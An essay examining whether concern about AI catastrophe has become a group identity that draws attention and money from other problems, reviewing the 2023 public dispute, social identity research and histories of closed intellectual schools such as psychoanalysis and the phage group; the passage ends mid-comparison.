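# Whether concern about AI risk can become a social identity that crowds out other problems

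## What the claim says and how it could be tested

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of an equally permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Nuclear war and engineered pandemics are familiar candidates. Some researchers add advanced AI, because people may build systems more capable than themselves and then fail to control them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized this idea in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The AI safety community consists of the researchers, funders and campaigners who work mainly to prevent such a catastrophe from AI.

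Critics say that worry about AI catastrophe has become a sign of group membership, and that people adopt it partly because their friends and colleagues have. They also say it draws attention, money and talented people away from other problems. Many of these critics belong to the AI ethics community, the researchers and campaigners who work mainly on harms AI does today, such as bias, surveillance and job loss. Others have no stake in AI ethics and have problems like climate change or nuclear weapons in mind.

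Many versions of the complaint involve effective altruism, a movement that tries to find, by evidence and argument, where money and work do the most good. Its members compare cause areas, which are broad problems that donors or workers can devote themselves to, such as global health or AI risk. Some of them hold a view known as longtermism. Müller and Spielkamp define it as the idea that far-future effects should dominate decisions over present concerns, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch. They are critics of longtermism, and their definition fits its strongest form. They acknowledge that a person can care about future generations without going that far.

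### The dispute of 2023

The quarrel became public a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 31,000 people eventually signed. The letter covered machine-made propaganda and the automation of jobs as well as extinction and the loss of control over civilization.

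Four researchers responded to the letter within days. The institute had cited their 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models to support it. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) agreed with some of the institute's proposals, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but wrote that its hypothetical risks were "the focus of a dangerous ideology called longtermism". They objected that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms, including the exploitation of workers, the theft of data, synthetic media and the concentration of power. This objection is overstated, since the institute had named propaganda and the power of "unelected tech leaders", but the letter did not mention the workers who filter the systems' outputs or the artists whose work companies take.

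On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement. Its signatories wanted the risk of extinction from AI treated as "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) added that the harms people already suffer from AI also need attention.

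Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) soon replied, in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, that a global priority has to be urgent as well as important. They asked whether extinction from AI was as pressing as the ongoing pandemic, the nuclear threat over Ukraine and climate change. They wrote that extreme risks belonged in the conversation but "should not dominate it". In June, *Nature* published an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The philosopher Huw Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, quotes the editorial's conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive".

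Critics made the charge of group identity in the same months. In July the Anchorage Daily News reprinted a *Washington Post* report on student AI safety clubs, *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023). It cited critics who find that the movement's claims can sound "closer to a religion than research", and who think it obsesses over one kind of catastrophe "to the exclusion of many others". Timnit Gebru, who once co-led Google's ethical AI team, told the *Post*, "The conversation is just hijacked." The investor Marc Andreessen had been blunter in June, writing in an essay for his venture capital firm a16z that "AI risk" had "developed into a cult". Andreessen wants AI to advance faster and has a financial interest in it. His essay likens the AI safety community to apocalyptic sects but doesn't measure what its members believe or how they treat doubters.

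Most of this argument weighed one kind of harm from AI against another. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay for the magazine *Noema*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues wrote that making AI extinction a global priority would probably draw attention away from more urgent problems that have nothing to do with AI, among them migration crises, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. Unlike most critics, they also explained how this might happen. Governments pass only so many laws in a year, academics can study only so many risks, and people take cues from one another about what deserves notice, so attention gathers in one place. This mechanism is plausible, but the essay has no figures to show that it has operated. Richards and colleagues do not want research on existential risk to stop, but they object to how highly it is ranked.

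Defenders answered that the concerns can coexist. Brauner and Chan (2023) had volunteered to help draft the extinction statement and collect signatures for it. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, they called the choice between present and future harms a "false dichotomy". They argued that both arise because nobody knows how to build AI systems that reliably do what their designers intend, and because competition pushes companies to release them anyway. Their example is a health system's algorithm that used past spending to estimate medical need. American institutions had spent less on Black patients, so the algorithm gave them less care than they needed, though no one had designed it to. Brauner and Chan expect the same kind of failure to do far more damage in more powerful systems. They concede that work on present harms and work on future harms sometimes differ.

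Their reply is a good answer to the charge that AI safety hurts AI ethics, but a much weaker one to the essay in *Noema*. Badly specified software is not the root cause of malaria or nuclear war, and better auditing of AI companies will not help prevent malaria.

The dispute resumed in the autumn of 2026. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball traces its return to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus responded in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) that a constant focus on the end of the world "has made the situation worse". In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), Gebru accused company leaders of advertising superintelligence "instead of discussing faulty, unreliable systems".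 Arvind Narayanan, who had asked in 2023 whether extinction was really urgent, instead described to Fortune a public backlash that combines "many different kinds of anxieties". If Narayanan is right, fear of extinction and anger about jobs may reinforce each other.

### Three claims in one

The complaint as critics usually make it contains a chain of three claims:

1. Concern about AI catastrophe has become a social identity, that is, a part of people's self-image that comes from belonging to a group.
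2. That identity narrows what members attend to.
3. Other problems then lose worry, public attention, money or careers.

Each of these claims can be true when the others are false. A tight-knit group might take nothing away from other problems, because it is small or because it attracts donors who would otherwise not have given to any cause. Editors might drop climate stories to make room for stories about AI risk without feeling any loyalty to the AI safety community. Evidence that attention has shifted is therefore not enough to show that social identity caused the shift.

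People can agree without sharing an identity, as the millions who believe that smoking causes cancer do. Better evidence of an identity would be that people describe themselves as members, take criticism of the group personally, keep most of their ties inside it, or lose standing when they voice doubts. The *Washington Post* report has some evidence of this sort, describing clubs on about 20 campuses, free books, subsidised offices and a habit of comparing one's "P(doom)", a personal estimate of the probability that advanced AI ends badly. But medical students also have clubs and jargon, and a young, well-funded profession would look much like this whether or not its members saw the work as part of who they are. A more telling detail is that Gabriel Mukobi, a Stanford student, published a plan for a new AI safety group that would "avoid targeted outreach to unaligned AI professors". That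 sorts outsiders by whether they agree, though it is only one blog post by one student. Researchers should apply the same test to critics, since contempt for "doomers" can also be a sign of group identity.

To test whether identity narrows attention, a researcher would need to follow people from before they joined, or compare members with non-members who think AI equally dangerous. Believing in a grave danger probably makes anyone think less about lesser ones, so a gap between members and non-members suggests an effect of membership only if the two groups are equally worried. An experimenter could also remind half of a sample of members about their membership and then ask everyone to divide a budget among several problems. These tests might even show that membership widens attention, since someone who joins an effective altruism club to talk about AI may first hear about malaria or factory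 farms there.

Testing whether concern about AI risk crowds out other problems requires measuring separately each thing those problems might lose. Surveys can track worry, and some researchers have run experiments on the distraction hypothesis, the claim that talk of existential risk from AI reduces concern about the harms AI does now. Counts of news stories and bills measure attention, grant databases track money, and job histories track careers. These need not all move together, because a front page has a fixed size while a charitable budget can grow. It also matters what is displaced. A story about human extinction from AI might replace one about biased algorithms, or it might replace celebrity news and take no coverage from other problems.

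### Crowding out and loss of share

Much of the argument about money runs together two things that a ledger can tell apart. Crowding out is a fall in the worry, attention, money or work given to one problem, caused by a rise in what another gets. Loss of share is a fall in a problem's percentage of the total, and it can happen while the amount that the problem receives grows. Take an invented foundation with two programmes:

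- Year one: $8 million for malaria, $2 million for AI risk.
- Year two: $10 million for malaria, $30 million for AI risk.

Malaria's share of the foundation's spending has dropped from 80 per cent to 25 per cent, but malaria work receives $2 million more than before. A critic could use the percentages alone to make this look like a disaster. It would be crowding out if the foundation had instead cut malaria funding to $6 million and moved the difference to AI.

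Real cases are harder to judge because a budget does not show what the foundation would have done otherwise. Suppose it had planned to give malaria $15 million in the second year, but cut that to $10 million to pay for AI. Malaria funding still rises, but it is $5 million lower than it would have been. Conversely, malaria grants may fall because a government took over the programme, and this can look like crowding out if AI grants happen to rise in the same year. A claim of crowding out therefore needs an estimate of what would have happened without the AI money, based on evidence such as a written plan, a similar funder that never took up AI, or a sudden change that had nothing to do with malaria.

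By this standard, a large funding figure for AI safety is weak evidence of crowding out. Müller and Spielkamp support their complaint about resources with the $336 million that Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker with roots in effective altruism, had directed to AI safety research. The sum shows that AI safety had a wealthy funder, but not whether other causes received less as a result. That may depend on whether the funder increased its total giving or divided the same budget differently.

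### Why priority for AI does not prove identity at work

A person could come to rank AI risk above hunger and war through their own calculations, so the ranking alone doesn't show that a group influenced them.

Price gives the simplest version of the reasoning, which is that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. His benchmark is commercial aviation, which he credits with about one serious accident in 10 million flights. He treats that rate as a very crude upper limit on the risk anyone should accept from AI that could cause human extinction. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people amounts to eight million expected deaths, before counting anyone not yet born. To conclude that donors should prioritize this risk, one also has to believe that money and work can lower it and that too few people are already trying. Open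 Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, made the second point in 2023, when he told the *Washington Post* that the theoretical risks "were not garnering sufficient attention from others".

Every step of this reasoning can be disputed. Richards and colleagues compare it to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a slim chance of hell should make everyone devout, and they think extinction by rogue AI extremely unlikely. Price replies that the worry about tiny probabilities is irrelevant because the probabilities experts give for AI are far from tiny. Müller and Spielkamp answer that those probabilities are opinions about something that has never happened, and that multiplying them by endless future generations will override any present concern. The timing is disputed too. In 2023 Lazar and colleagues supposed that most signatories thought runaway AI "a way off yet", whereas Brauner and Chan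 reported that many of them feared losing control within this decade or the next ones. By September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within ten years above 10 per cent. A person can take either side of these disputes about probability, method and timing without identifying with a group. If Müller and Spielkamp's objection is sound, it even explains the narrowing of concern without any appeal to identity, since the method would have the same effect on someone who belonged to no group.

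People can hold a well-supported belief because they want to belong to the group that shares it. Mukobi, for example, cared about animal welfare as a sophomore and found extinction by AI hard to believe. Then he joined Stanford's effective altruism club, and by 2022 AI was advancing so fast that the old warnings looked prescient to him. Either the club or the evidence could have changed his mind, and he may not be able to tell which. The two explanations lead to different predictions. If the evidence changed students' minds, those who saw the same advances but never joined a club should have shifted in roughly the same proportion, and members should shift back when a forecast fails. Members should instead keep the priority while changing their reasons for it if they hold it in order to belong.

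## How a shared opinion becomes a group identity

People may need very little in common before they start to favour one another. Around 1970 Henri Tajfel, a social psychologist at the University of Bristol, began to test how little. Much of the later research on group identity builds on or challenges those experiments.

### Minimal groups

Tajfel's team asked 14- and 15-year-olds to guess how many dots they had seen on a screen, or to choose between paintings by Paul Klee and Wassily Kandinsky. The team then told each participant in private which group they belonged to, such as the "overestimators" or the Kandinsky group. *Minimal Group Effect*, by Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas, explains that the team assigned participants at random, although the groups appeared to be based on their answers. Participants didn't know who else was in their group and had nothing to quarrel about. Psychologists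 call such groups minimal.

Each participant then divided money between two other people, knowing only their code numbers and groups. Participants could not pay themselves. They had to pick from a fixed list of splits, called a payoff matrix. Here is an invented and much shortened one:

| | Split A | Split B | Split C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member of the participant's own group | 7 | 13 | 19 |
| Member of the other group | 1 | 13 | 25 |

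A participant who wants the most for their own group picks C, as does one who wants the highest combined total for both groups. Someone who values equality picks B. Only someone who wants to beat the other group picks A, because it gives the member of their own group 12 fewer points in exchange for a lead of six. Real booklets contain several matrices that set these aims against one another. *The Effect of Trait Self-Awareness, Self-Reflection, and Perceptions of Choice Meaningfulness* describes how researchers use the answers to calculate a "pull score", which measures how strongly each aim influenced the participant.

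Participants reliably favoured their own group (the in-group) over people outside it (the out-group). Tajfel and Turner (1979) report in *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict* that participants cared more about a lead over the out-group than about the in-group's own profit, although fairness also influenced them. Tajfel and Michael Billig found the same favouritism in 1973 when they told participants that the groups were random.

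One objection is that teenagers who are told only which group people belong to will guess that the experimenter wants the groups to matter. Tajfel and Turner answered that only a tiny minority of participants had any idea of the hypothesis when researchers asked them afterwards, and that this minority did not always act on it. They also asked why a mere hint should produce rivalry so much more easily than cooperation. These answers are reasonable, but the situation is still strange. *Manufacturing Pessimism*, a critique of how social psychologists present their classic studies, points out that people outside a laboratory usually know who needs the money, who has earned it and who has helped them before. The experiments are therefore weak evidence of how strong the bias is in ordinary life.

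The basic result has replicated well. Rahal and Spuntrup (2025), in *Cognitive processes of ingroup favoritism across 20 countries*, found favouritism in every country they studied, though its size varied. *Is there prejudice from thin air?* also found that people rated their own minimal group more highly, but it did not replicate an earlier finding that anger creates automatic bias against the other group. Most participants in experiments of this kind have been students in rich countries. The Psychological Science Accelerator's *PSA008* sets out a plan to test more than 200 people in each of more than 50 nations. According to Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues, the bias grows when people believe they chose their group or that its members share a common fate. People who join a cause usually believe both.

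The cause of the favouritism is less settled. In Tajfel's design, members of the same group also appear to have given similar answers, so participants might be rewarding similarity rather than membership. The University of Sydney's *Discrimination can arise from individual, random differences* (2025) describes seven experiments, with more than 1,400 British participants, in which Eliane Deschrijver and Richard Ramsey removed the groups. Participants chose a painting, estimated dots or tossed a coin, then learned one other person's result and gave that person money. On average they gave 43.1 per cent more to someone whose result matched theirs, even when the match was a coin toss.

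This conflicts with Billig and Tajfel's earlier finding that random groups produced more discrimination than similarity without groups. Ramsey's slides for the study, *Group bias and discrimination*, include a direct comparison of 476 people in which the bias looked much the same with and without groups. Ramsey adds that the two researchers do not claim that groups and identity are unimportant. But their result matters for any charge of tribalism, because a person who worries about AI may favour others who worry simply because they agree, not because they share a social identity.

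### When people see themselves as a group

Tajfel and Turner built social identity theory to explain the minimal-group results. They assumed that people want to think well of themselves and get part of their self-image from their groups. People judge those groups by comparing them with others, so they look for ways in which their own group is better. If it compares badly, they may leave it or try to raise its standing.

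Tajfel and Turner also expected people to feel the most pressure to set their group apart from groups close enough for a meaningful comparison. Turner tested this with 144 male undergraduates, who discussed a topic in groups of three and then rated their own group's work and a rival group's. On some measures, students were more biased against a group from their own field of study than against one from a different field. If this holds more widely, we should expect the AI safety community to compete harder with the AI ethics community than with malaria charities.

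Psychologists have had more trouble confirming the motive. If people favour their group to feel better about themselves, low self-esteem should increase favouritism, and favouritism should raise self-esteem. *Self-esteem, ingroup favoritism, and outgroup evaluations* (Rivera, Vu and Backstrom, 2024) notes that a major 1998 review of these two predictions found mixed results.

Social identity theory leaves open why a person feels like a member of one group rather than another at a given moment. After Tajfel died in 1982, Turner and other colleagues took up that question in self-categorization theory. Hornsey (2008), in *Social Identity Theory and Self-categorization Theory*, explains that people can see themselves as individuals, as members of some group, or simply as human beings. Which view wins depends partly on how easily a category comes to mind and partly on how well it fits the people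 present. A category fits well when its members differ little from each other and a lot from everyone else. Turner's school expresses this as the meta-contrast ratio:

meta-contrast ratio = average difference between insiders and outsiders ÷ average difference among insiders

Suppose five people in a seminar rate the danger from AI from 1 (none) to 10 (extreme). Three answer 7, 8 and 9, and the other two answer 5 and 6.

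- The differences among the first three are 1, 1 and 2, an average of 1.33.
- The six differences between one of the three and one of the other two are 2, 1, 3, 2, 4 and 3, an average of 2.5.
- The ratio is 2.5 ÷ 1.33, or about 1.9.

If people who answer 1 and 2 replace the two moderates, the average difference among the three worriers is still 1.33, but their average difference from the outsiders rises to 6.5, and the ratio rises to about 4.9. The theory predicts that the three will now feel much more like a group, even though none of them has changed their mind.

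Researchers can calculate the same ratio for a single person, to see who represents the group best. With the sceptics in the room, the worrier at 8 scores 6.5, the one at 9 scores 5.0 and the one at 7 scores 3.7. The people at 7 and 9 are equally far from the middle of their group, but the more alarmed one seems more typical because that person is further from the sceptics. This is one explanation for group polarization, the tendency of members' opinions to move further in the direction their group already favours.

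An outsider can also unite people who disagree. Two people at 5 and 8 may think of each other as opponents. If someone at 1 joins them, they differ from the newcomer by an average of 5.5 and from each other by only 3, which gives a ratio of 1.8. In *Stereotype bias* (2010), a paper on formal models of this process, two simulated people who at first class themselves as different come to see themselves as one group in this way. The paper's model uses a more complicated function than the plain ratio, which is undefined when insiders agree exactly because their average difference is zero.

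People seem to see their group differently depending on which other group they compare it with. *A Social Identity Analysis of Climate Change and Environmental Attitudes and Behaviors* (Fielding and Hornsey, 2016) describes an experiment in which British participants judged the British to be greener when they compared them with Americans than when they compared them with Swedes. Their own environmental values and intentions shifted in the same direction. So how a group sees itself depends on its choice of opponents as well as on the beliefs it started with.

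### Groups that form around an opinion

People have a nationality and gender before they have any views, whereas members of an opinion-based group feel that they belong together because they share an opinion. *Public division about climate change rooted in conflicting socio-political identities* (Bliuc, McGarty and colleagues, 2015) uses abortion as an example. A male, Republican Catholic in the United States is more likely to be pro-life than pro-choice, but people's opinions on abortion, rather than their gender or religion, define the two sides of the conflict.

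Bliuc and colleagues asked whether climate change divides Americans in the same way. They surveyed 328 self-described believers in human-caused climate change and 120 self-described sceptics through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Participants read a short explanation of the two labels and chose the one closer to their views. They answered ten questions about how invested they felt in being a believer or a sceptic, three about their anger at the other side, and three about whether their own side could achieve its goals. The researchers also asked what political action participants intended to take, and let them allocate a real dollar. Believers could give any part of it to the Climate Reality Project, Al Gore's group, and sceptics could give any part to the Heartland Institute, a think tank that promotes climate scepticism. The rest went to an animal charity.

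Identity, anger and confidence in the group were so closely correlated that the researchers combined them into one factor, group consciousness. The study therefore does not show how much identity or anger would predict alone, and Bliuc and colleagues leave open which of them comes first. People on both sides who scored higher on group consciousness intended to do more for their cause and gave it more of the dollar. Campaigning may also make people angrier and make them feel more like members.

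The paper concludes that believers and sceptics "are members of opposing sides in a conflict", which seems a little strong for these data. On a scale from 1 to 7, average identification was 4.12 for believers and 3.80 for sceptics. Both are close to the midpoint, and the survey had given everyone a label. Anger differed more, at 4.10 for believers and 2.84 for sceptics. On the other hand, the participants came from the general public, and activists would presumably have scored higher. Party loyalty predicted group consciousness among believers but not among sceptics, so the sceptics' identity may be more than loyalty to the Republican Party, though a sample of 120 could easily miss a modest link.

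Climate opinions have been tied to party politics for decades, so a survey about them can't show that agreement alone is enough to create an identity. *The likes that bind* (2024) tested whether it is in two preregistered online experiments, using novel opinions unconnected to existing groups. In the first, with 1,168 participants, people who shared a new opinion identified with one another more strongly than members of minimal groups did. In the second, with 505, a shared opinion produced stronger identification than having something else in common. In both experiments, seeing other people's opinions also polarized participants' own, and the researchers' analysis suggests that this happened through identification.

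This is good evidence that a shared opinion can create an identity without help from party, class or religion. It doesn't show that the feeling lasts beyond the session, or that a person would give up anything for it. The internet may give people many chances to repeat the experience because, as *Polarization is the psychological foundation of collective engagement* notes, a stranger's opinions are often all that anyone online knows about them. Repetition could strengthen the identity if *Strategic attitude expressions as identity performance and identity creation in interaction* is right that people voice a group's view because they feel like members, and that voicing it makes them feel more like members.

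### What changes once people identify

The critics' second claim is that identity narrows what people pay attention to. Psychologists have rarely tested this directly, but they have studied three effects that could cause it.

The first is conformity. Self-categorization theory holds that when a group identity comes to mind, people see themselves less as individuals and more as examples of a typical member. They sincerely adopt what they take to be that member's views, because they expect to agree with people like themselves. Fielding and Hornsey cite surveys in which Democrats and Republicans, or supporters of different Australian parties, differ over climate change. They concede that some people choose a party because of their views on the climate, so a survey cannot separate conformity from selection. In the one experiment they knew of at the time that could, reminding supporters of Australia's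 conservative parties of their political identity reduced their belief in human-caused climate change and their support for climate policies. This result supports the theory, but one experiment in one country is weak evidence for a general rule.

There is more evidence on distrust of outsiders, but it conflicts. Fielding and Hornsey describe an experiment in which Democrats and Republicans each judged an identically worded welfare policy to be less moral and less acceptable when they thought the other party had proposed it. People can respond to scientific findings in the same way. In *Social Identity Threat Motivates Science-Discrediting Online Comments*, gamers saw reports of research that either threatened or vindicated their group. Those who identified strongly as gamers were more likely to rate the threatening study poorly and to post comments against it. The odds of a bias towards disliking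 it rose by 46 per cent with each additional unit of identification.

*Discrepancy and Disliking Do Not Induce Negative Opinion Shifts* (Takács, Flache and Mäs, 2016) reports two experiments in which participants did not shift away from the opinions of people they disliked or widely disagreed with. They generally moved towards the other person's opinion, and moved further when the initial disagreement was larger. The experiments concerned differences between individuals, so they do not rule out a shift away from opponents' opinions when group loyalties are at stake. But they suggest that outsiders can still persuade people who encounter their arguments and consider them.

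The remaining effect is that people adopt opinions as a package. Someone may join a group over one issue and then adopt its views on logically unrelated ones. *'Us versus Them'*, from the German business school Frankfurt School, describes a preregistered experiment with nearly 13,000 Americans. Some participants thought about a social group that they found threatening before they answered political questions, while others answered first. Thinking about the threat first increased disagreement between groups by 8 to 35 per cent, depending on the topic, on issues ranging from income inequality to abortion. If an identity carries a whole set of views, one would expect a shift across such different topics. But participants may only have expressed old views more firmly, and the experiment did not follow anyone as they joined a group and adopted new ones.

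Some groups also form among people who agree on one thing and little else. In Australia, opposition to fracking for coal seam gas brought together environmentalists, farmers, conservative politicians and media presenters. Fielding and Hornsey count this as a new social identity, with mining companies and government agencies as the out-group. Its members presumably kept their other disagreements, which makes it hard to argue that every opinion-based group must make its members adopt a whole set of opinions.

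### Identity as a reason to act

Campaigns may depend on group identity, which critics usually treat as a flaw. One person's letter or march rarely changes a policy, so a purely self-interested supporter would leave the work to others. People who see the cause as part of who they are have another reason to take part. Fielding and Hornsey summarize a meta-analysis by Martijn van Zomeren and colleagues, which pooled the results of many studies and found that people who identified more strongly with a group were more willing to take collective action. The link was strongest when the group was disadvantaged or was itself a social movement.

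People may say they are willing to act and then not do it, and activism can strengthen identity as well as result from it. Still, the finding agrees with the climate study, in which donations rose with group consciousness. It also means that signs of group identity among people who work on a problem are not a reason to dismiss the problem. The American civil rights movement, for example, depended on solidarity, and that did not make segregation any less harmful.

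The same solidarity that strengthens members' commitment to a movement can put outsiders off. Fielding and Hornsey report that people stereotype environmentalists as militant and eccentric. In one experiment, readers of an article about sustainability had weaker intentions to act on it when its author was a typical environmentalist, someone who organizes rallies, than when the author was atypical.

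A strong group identity can also coexist with a broader one. In the climate study, believers identified with their own side more than sceptics did, but they also identified more with humanity as a whole, at 3.20 against 2.78 on a scale from 1 to 5. Because the two groups had different politics, this does not prove that commitment to a cause broadens anyone's sympathies, but it is evidence against the idea that narrow and broad identities must trade off. Self-categorization theory gives some support to that idea, since it predicts that when one level of identity becomes prominent, the others recede. But the theory describes what is on a person's mind at a given moment, and someone who thinks like a campaigner at a rally can think like a parent or a citizen the next day.

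Much depends on what the group expects of its members. Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues report that reminders of loyalty and competition increased bias in minimal-group experiments, while reminders of equality reduced it. If members conform to the typical member, a group that admires single-mindedness should become narrower over time, but the same pressure could keep members' interests broad in a group that admires people who compare many problems and change their minds.

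## How schools of thought become closed communities

The groups in Tajfel's laboratory lasted only as long as the experiment, but a school of thought can last for generations and acquire teachers, journals, jobs and some means of deciding who belongs. *On the Acrimoniousness of Intellectual Disputes* (2002) argues that intellectuals carry on conflicts so differently from street gangs, ethnic movements and states that their disputes need a separate theory.

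### Fleck's inner and outer circles

Ludwik Fleck, a Polish microbiologist, gave an early account of such groups in the 1930s. He called any set of people who exchange ideas a thought collective. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ludwik Fleck* explains that a collective may last only one conversation, in which people say things that none of them would have thought of alone. If they keep talking, they develop a shared mood that holds them together and a thought style, which is a shared way of noticing and judging things. Astronomers and astrologers both study the planets, but members of each group understand one another well and the other group hardly at all.

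Once a thought style becomes complicated, the group that shares it divides into an inner circle of specialists and an outer circle of interested lay people. In physics, the inner circle consists of physicists, and the outer circle includes physics teachers and readers of popular science. The outer circle trusts the specialists, who need its approval to justify their work. Newcomers learn a technical vocabulary that has what Fleck called a "thought-charm", so mastering it feels like an initiation and gives them a sense of mission.

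All of this happens in healthy sciences too. Fleck thought that whether a collective was open or dogmatic depended on which circle had more power. A dominant inner circle can demand obedience, restrict entry and judge new ideas by the teachings of a past master. Where the outer circle is stronger, specialists have to earn its trust, and anyone who learns enough may check their claims and join them. Fleck classed most religions as dogmatic and the sciences as open, although people who missed out on schooling have little real chance of entering a science. The evidence for this scheme is thin. Fleck drew mainly on episodes from the history of medicine, and a later scholar, Eva Hedfors, has questioned how well he knew that history.

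### From a loose network to a specialty

The sociologist Nicholas Mullins tried to describe how a group develops over time. Mullins (1972), in *The development of a scientific specialty*, studied the phage group, biologists who worked on viruses that infect bacteria. A year later he applied the same model to American sociology. Harvey (2012), in *Social Research Glossary*, describes its four stages:

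1. In the normal stage, a few researchers have come to see a problem in the same new way. They may never have met, and they have no students in common.
2. In the network stage, pairs and trios write to each other, work together and recruit. The group goes no further without a research breakthrough. If it gets one, it may publish a statement of its programme.
3. In the cluster stage, three or more established researchers and their students gather around leading figures at one or a few institutions. The group acquires a name and a culture, and its members' outside contacts narrow.
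4. In the specialty stage, students find posts elsewhere, and universities train and hire people for the new field. Members no longer all know one another, and the community spirit fades.

Most groups never reach the fourth stage. If the model is right, a group is most at risk of becoming closed in the third stage, when a few people in a few places control both training and reputation. If the group succeeds, the risk then passes because its members scatter.

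Harvey objects that Mullins inferred the model's generality from a few unsystematic illustrations, and that the model doesn't explain how posts and money reach one group rather than another. Murray (1994), in *Theory Groups and the Study of Language in North America*, gave a related theory by Griffith and Mullins a harder test. He included linguists around whom no group ever formed, because studying only successful groups can't show why they succeeded. He simplified the theory as a result.

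Frickel and Gross (2005), in *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, compared schools of thought to protest movements instead. They define a scientific or intellectual movement as a collective effort to pursue a research programme that other people in the field resist. They offer four propositions:

1. A movement is more likely to emerge when high-status intellectuals are unhappy with the dominant ideas of the day.
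2. It is more likely to succeed when its members can get funding, jobs, data and prestige.
3. It is more likely to succeed when it has more places where members can spend time with potential recruits, such as laboratories, conferences and retreats.
4. Its success depends on whether members present their ideas in a way that speaks to the concerns of people already in the field.

In their fourth proposition, which brings in group psychology, Frickel and Gross say they think that presenting an idea well depends on "intellectual identity", roughly a scholar's sense of what kind of thinker they are. Understanding Society's *Mechanisms and intellectual movements* (2014) objects that they list favourable conditions but hardly discuss the mechanisms by which those conditions work. The post also notes that its own approach to social science would qualify as a movement under their definition.

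The definition is so broad that being a movement in this sense is no evidence that a group is closed or mistaken. Luke Muehlhauser (2014), in *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*, interviewed Frickel for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit that Muehlhauser then ran. Frickel thought the belief that the best new ideas drive science by themselves was largely mistaken. He said ideas also need champions who build alliances, as when climate scientists had to organize because their opponents had organized first. The theory explains why some movements succeed, but not why some of the successful ones become closed to outsiders.

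### Psychoanalysis

Sigmund Freud developed his main ideas in Vienna in the 1890s with few allies. In 1902 he invited Alfred Adler and three other doctors to discuss them on Wednesday evenings. Within a few years Freud was also corresponding with Carl Jung and other psychiatrists at the Burghölzli, a respected hospital in Zurich. These contacts formed a network in Mullins's sense, and the Zurich doctors gave it the prestige that Frickel and Gross consider so useful. The network became a cluster between 1908 and 1910, with a congress, a yearbook and an international association under Jung's presidency.

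Adler was the first major dissenter. He thought neurosis came from feelings of inferiority and the struggle to overcome them, whereas Freud traced it to repressed sexuality. The Vienna society discussed Adler's views over several evenings in early 1911, and Freud rejected them. Adler gave up the society's presidency and soon left. That October the remaining members voted that nobody could belong to both their society and Adler's new one, and his supporters walked out. Eugen Bleuler, the director of the Burghölzli, resigned from the international association the same year. He had told Freud that "all or nothing" loyalty suited religions and political parties but harmed science.

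Next, Jung wanted to widen Freud's idea of libido beyond sexual energy. Freud ended their friendship in January 1913, and Jung left the association the following year. Both departures were formally resignations, though people often call them expulsions. The two men resigned under pressure that left them little choice, and each founded a rival school.

As Freud's friendship with Jung was failing, the Welsh analyst Ernest Jones proposed a private committee of loyal followers. It began in 1912 with Jones, Karl Abraham, Sándor Ferenczi, Otto Rank and Hanns Sachs, and Max Eitingon joined later. They promised not to publicly depart from basic doctrines, such as repression and infantile sexuality, without first discussing it with the others. Freud insisted on secrecy and gave each of them an antique engraved stone, which they wore in rings. The committee was a smaller group within the inner circle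 that Fleck described. It did not prevent dissent even among its members, and Rank also broke with Freud in the mid-1920s.

The Berlin Psychoanalytic Institute, which opened in 1920, required candidates to undergo a training analysis themselves, as well as attend lectures and treat patients under supervision. In 1925 the international association set up a commission to spread such standards. The rule had a sensible purpose, since analysts who don't know their own blind spots may harm their patients. But it also required candidates to confide in a senior member of the school before joining it. The analyst could treat a candidate's doubts about the theory as "resistance", a symptom to work through rather than an objection to answer.

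As students of psychoanalysis moved to London, New York and elsewhere, the new institutes adopted the same entrance requirement. Contrary to Mullins's model, the field spread without becoming less closed or more impersonal. It was never completely closed, though. In the 1940s the followers of Melanie Klein and Anna Freud fought bitterly over the analysis of children, and the British society kept both camps by giving them separate training courses.

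### The phage group

The phage group might have seemed just as clannish to a visitor in the late 1940s. Its leader, Max Delbrück, was a physicist who had turned to biology to learn how genes work. In 1944 he persuaded colleagues to concentrate on the same seven viruses so that they could compare results. The next year he started a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor, a laboratory near New York. In *Celebrating 60 Years of the Cold Spring Harbor Phage Course*, Johnston describes the course as instrumental in shaping molecular biology. Franklin Stahl, a member of the group, later recalled that people sometimes called it the Phage Church, with Delbrück as pope.

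Delbrück had great authority within his school, but evidence could change his mind. For years he doubted that a bacterium could carry a dormant virus and pass it on to its descendants. In Paris, André Lwoff isolated single bacteria under a microscope and watched them divide, and in 1950 he and his colleagues reported that ultraviolet light activated the dormant virus. Delbrück accepted the result, and the dispute ended without anyone having to found a rival school.

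The two groups differed in who could check and reward their members' work:

- Phage researchers published in general journals such as *Genetics*, whose editors had no stake in the group. Freud's circle controlled its own journals and, from 1919, its own publishing house.
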